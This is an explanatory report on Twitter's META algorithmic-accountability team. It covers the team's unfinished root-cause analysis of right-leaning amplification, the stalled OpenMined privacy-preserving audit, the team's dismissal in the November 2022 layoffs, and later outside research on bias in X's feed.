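By the time Belli and colleagues posted the racial audit in November 2022, nearly everyone in META had lost their job. Two pieces of work were openly unfinished. Twitter had not explained why ranking helped right-wing parties more than their rivals, and it had not given outsiders a way to check that result against the original data. Several other promises are harder to judge because Twitter never reported what became of them, though staff may have worked on them.

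### The hold and the layoffs

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and took control in late October. Around the time of the layoffs, Chowdhury told WIRED that META's work was on hold because of the acquisition, according to The Quint's *Twitter’s Workforce Cut in Half*. "We were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat," she told WIRED, as quoted in Analytics Insight's *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter, Yet Fired the Team Behind It!*

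Neither account includes the date the hold began, and the hold did not stop all work. Twitter joined an international project on algorithm research in September, and Belli and colleagues showed their poster in October. Other research also suffered. According to an investigation excerpted by the Social Science Research Council (2022), numerous researchers on Twitter's "health" projects, which included work against extremism, quit amid the chaos of the takeover.

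On the evening of Thursday 3 November, Twitter emailed its staff warning of layoffs. Gizmodo (2022) found posts from about half a dozen META members who said they had lost their jobs. Chowdhury shared a screenshot that seemed to show her locked out of her work email, with the words "Has it already started? Happy layoff eve!" Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager, wrote that "the team is gone", and with it the company's research on algorithmic amplification, transparency and choice. Kristian Lum, the head of research, wrote that Twitter had let go "the entire META team minus one" and that she was sad about what the team "could and would have accomplished".

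The posts that Gizmodo collected date from the night the layoffs started. They are better evidence of when META was dismissed than Fortune (2023), which later placed the dismissal days before the main layoffs. *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reported that about half of the company's 7,500 employees lost their jobs and that Musk blamed losses of more than $4 million a day. Cuts on this scale would probably have hit a small research team whatever Musk thought of it, though some commentators thought he had removed META because he disliked its work, and they may be right.

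### Why ranking helped the right more

In the blog post that accompanied the political study, Twitter gave two possible explanations for the gap. Engineers might have built the algorithm in a way that gave some politicians "preferential treatment", or the gap might come from how people used the site. Twitter considered only the first a problem. It wrote that it needed further root-cause analysis before deciding what, if anything, to change.

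A month later the team still had only theories about the cause. Williams told Platformer that the weights in the recommendation system might be partly responsible. Another possibility was that right-wing politicians wrote tweets that drew more comments, which the system then rewarded. Chowdhury said that finding a bias often reveals little about its cause, unlike in cybersecurity, where an investigator who finds out how an attacker got in can usually identify the weakness.

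Twitter's two explanations are also hard to separate, because a ranking score mixes them together. Suppose an algorithm scores each tweet like this:

$$\text{score} = 1 \times P(\text{like}) + 10 \times P(\text{reply})$$

A left-wing politician's tweet has a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. A right-wing politician's tweet has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. The formula counts a reply ten times as much as a like, so the left-wing tweet scores 0.16 and the right-wing tweet scores 0.24 and appears higher in the feed. If likes and replies counted equally, the scores would be 0.07 and 0.06, and the left-wing tweet would appear higher. The formula does not include party. The right-wing tweet ranks higher because people are more likely to reply to it and because the company chose to give replies that much weight.

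Twitter could have tested a mechanism like this by changing one weight for a random group of users and remeasuring the amplification ratios. As for a remedy, Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted Twitter to engage in "social engineering of people's voices", but that she did not want unfair political bias either.

The work was still unfinished in the autumn of 2022. A United Nations guide to privacy technology (2023) describes finding the cause as something META "aims" to do. The passage probably dates from the last weeks before the layoffs, because it refers to META as a working team and the same case study mentions a summit held in September 2022. The company does not appear to have published a root-cause analysis since then.

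### The plan to let outsiders check the result

Twitter had offered researchers aggregated data from the political study, but the data was too limited for them to repeat the study in full or ask new questions. The company could not easily release the underlying records, which showed what individual people had seen and done on the site. In October 2021 it said it was close to agreeing a partnership that would let outsiders analyse such records without seeing them.

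Twitter and its partner OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source privacy software, announced the arrangement on 20 January 2022. Twitter planned to have outsiders first repeat the political analysis on synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble the real ones) and hoped to open up the real data afterwards. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* credited META with driving the project and warned that the technology still needed testing in realistic conditions.

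In outline, Twitter would load a dataset onto a server running OpenMined's software, PySyft. A researcher elsewhere could write ordinary analysis code and run it on that server, but could not see the records or any intermediate result. The software would add random noise to the final answer before releasing it, so that nobody could work out whether a particular person's data had affected the answer. This technique is called differential privacy. The software would also keep a "privacy budget" for each person in the dataset, which limited how much a researcher could learn about them over many questions.

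Noise distorts small totals much more than large ones. If the software typically shifts a count by about 20, a party that reached 11,040 people still has almost the same amplification ratio, but a backbench politician who reached 30 might appear to have reached 10 or 50. The method therefore suited the study's comparison of parties better than its comparison of individual politicians, and it would have worked poorly for the smallest counties in the racial audit.

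Researchers could use the first stage to test the software, but they needed the second to check the study's finding. Twitter's synthetic records were based on its own data, so an outsider who found the same pattern in them would have confirmed only that the records reproduced the original data accurately.

There is no evidence that they reached it. The United Nations guide listed the project as an "Ongoing Proof of Concept". In the current phase, a trusted outsider was to reproduce the results on synthetic data, the largest set of which had about a billion rows. Real data would come in a later phase. The guide reported that people could query a dataset on the server without viewing it, but it gave no reproduced figures for any party. The case study's listed contributors were all OpenMined or Twitter staff, including Chowdhury, Lum and Williams, so this was the partners' own assessment. The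 Royal Society's *From privacy to partnership* (2023), published two months after the layoffs, still described the first replication as future work.

The fundraising site Open Collective lists Twitter among the largest contributors to the nonprofit OpenMined, at $498,960, but does not show how much of that paid for the replication.

### The successor project

In September 2022 the partnership became part of a larger project to let independent researchers study recommendation algorithms, with Twitter, Microsoft, OpenMined and the US government as partners. The leaders of New Zealand and France announced the project through the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies against extremist content. The two countries had founded the alliance after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in 2019.

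Six weeks later Twitter cut META. In *What does Elon Musk's Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?*, Luczak-Roesch (2022) wrote that the whole team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone and that the project was unlikely to produce anything.

The project went ahead, apparently without an audit of Twitter. The British government's case study *OpenMined* records that the first phase ended on 11 November 2023, with the software running at two companies, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Four outside researchers had used it. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reported that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

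*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), however, mentions a "similar" collaboration with Twitter in the same phase, but gives no details or results. Neither OpenMined's summary nor the British case study includes Twitter among the platforms audited. Some preparatory work may have taken place at Twitter, but it produced no published replication of the political study.

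The later project suggests that the method was workable, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the Twitter replication never appeared. The method also had a weakness that better software could not fix, because the company could approve or refuse every question in the deployments Beers and Toner describe. They argue that legislation should require companies to cooperate with important research they would prefer to decline. Without such a law, a new owner who lost interest in an audit could end it.

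### Promises with no reported outcome

Chowdhury also told WIRED that META had been doing important new research on political bias. The Quint relayed that the work might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints. Fortune and Analytics Insight mention the same research, but both cite WIRED, so they do not confirm it independently.

None of these reports describes the method or the findings, and Chowdhury's remark establishes little more than that work was under way. The research may have been the missing root-cause analysis, but the word "penalising" hints at a different subject. The 2021 study measured whose tweets Twitter's ranking spread further, while a study of penalties might look at whose tweets its rules or filters held back.

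There is even less evidence of work on Twitter's less specific promises of explainable systems and more choice over feeds. By late 2021 Dorsey had imagined an app store for algorithms, but Williams told Platformer she was not sure Twitter could move straight to such a marketplace. She preferred controls within Twitter's own system, such as a setting for how much profanity a reader would tolerate. In a farewell post, Deitchman described the team as "researching and pushing for" algorithmic choice, which suggests that the team had not yet achieved it.

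META had also built the Responsible ML Workbench, a set of fairness tools for use inside Twitter. In January 2022 the company said it wanted to use privacy technology to make the workbench available to more staff. Wider access would have helped with Chowdhury's original aim of having engineers check their own models. It is unknown how many teams used the workbench or whether anyone maintained it after November.

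No journal version of the racial audit appears to exist, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit, either with Twitter's original method or with a better one.

Some of META's former researchers continued working on the problems the team had exposed. In the Institute for Experiential AI's profile *How do the World’s Most Popular Algorithms Lead to Bias?* (2023), Lazovich described an essay written with Lum on the faults of amplification research. One fault is that researchers often fail to say what neutral feed they are comparing the real one with, which was also the central weakness of the racial audit. Lazovich proposed measuring "algorithmic inequality" as one alternative.

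An inequality measure can show, without racial labels, that a few people receive most of the impressions in a feed. But if a tenth of authors receive half of all impressions, the measure is the same whether those authors are Black or White. An auditor still needs to know who they are to find out whether one group is losing out.

### What outsiders have measured since

Outside researchers have made more progress on politics, where they can label accounts from public information. They have used three quite different methods.

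Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) studied X's "For You" feed, the algorithmic version of the Home timeline, during the 2024 US presidential election. They created 120 automated accounts and collected more than 9 million tweets. Accounts set up to lean left or right saw more from their own side and less from the other. New accounts with no political history saw feeds that leaned right. Tweets from a small number of popular users took up a large share of the feeds.

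Automated accounts let researchers control whom each "user" follows, which makes differences in the feeds easier to interpret, but the accounts do not behave like people. A right-leaning default feed is also a different finding from Twitter's in 2021. If more of the popular political accounts on X lean right than left, a new user might see mostly right-wing posts even if ranking did not boost them. An amplification ratio would account for that imbalance.

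*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* avoided the problem of artificial behaviour by using real people's feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues went further and randomly assigned real users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Their experiment is the closest outside equivalent to Twitter's control group, and it could also test the effect on readers, whereas Twitter's own study had measured only reach. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but moving them the other way had no comparable effect.

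Together, these studies make it likely that ranking on X still favours conservative content in the United States. They cannot show that the cause is the same as in 2020, because both the algorithm and the site's users have changed since then. Outside researchers also cannot complete the root-cause analysis, because they cannot change the algorithm's weights and measure the effect across the site.

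Race is much harder to study from outside. An author whose tweets reach one user in 10,000 on a given day would turn up in a random sample of 120 feeds about once every 83 days. Researchers with a small panel can therefore track famous politicians, but they will almost never see tweets from the ordinary people whose reach the racial audit compared. X now displays view counts on posts, so researchers could also measure reach that way if they had a panel of users whose race they knew. But those counts combine views in the feed, in search and on profiles, so researchers could not use them to isolate the effect of ranking.

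Researchers have also lost access to data. One told Canada's parliament in October 2024 that she could no longer ask some of the questions about X that she had asked in a 2019 study of political candidates (openparliament.ca, 2024). In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and found that restrictions on the platforms' data interfaces prevented outsiders from verifying algorithmic amplification, among other things. They saw a growing mismatch between these restrictions and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access to data.

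That law also requires X to assess the risks its service creates in the EU, including discrimination. The duty is limited to the EU, so X could meet it without comparing the reach of Black and White users in the United States. The county method would also be hard to apply in Europe, where many countries do not collect census data on race.

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published source code for its recommendation system, which went beyond anything it had announced in April 2021. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a system for predicting engagement of the kind most large platforms use. An auditor can learn from such code what the designers chose to reward, but not which groups benefit. Finding that out would also require what Twitter had in 2022: records of who saw what, unranked feeds for comparison, and a rough substitute for the missing racial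 data.
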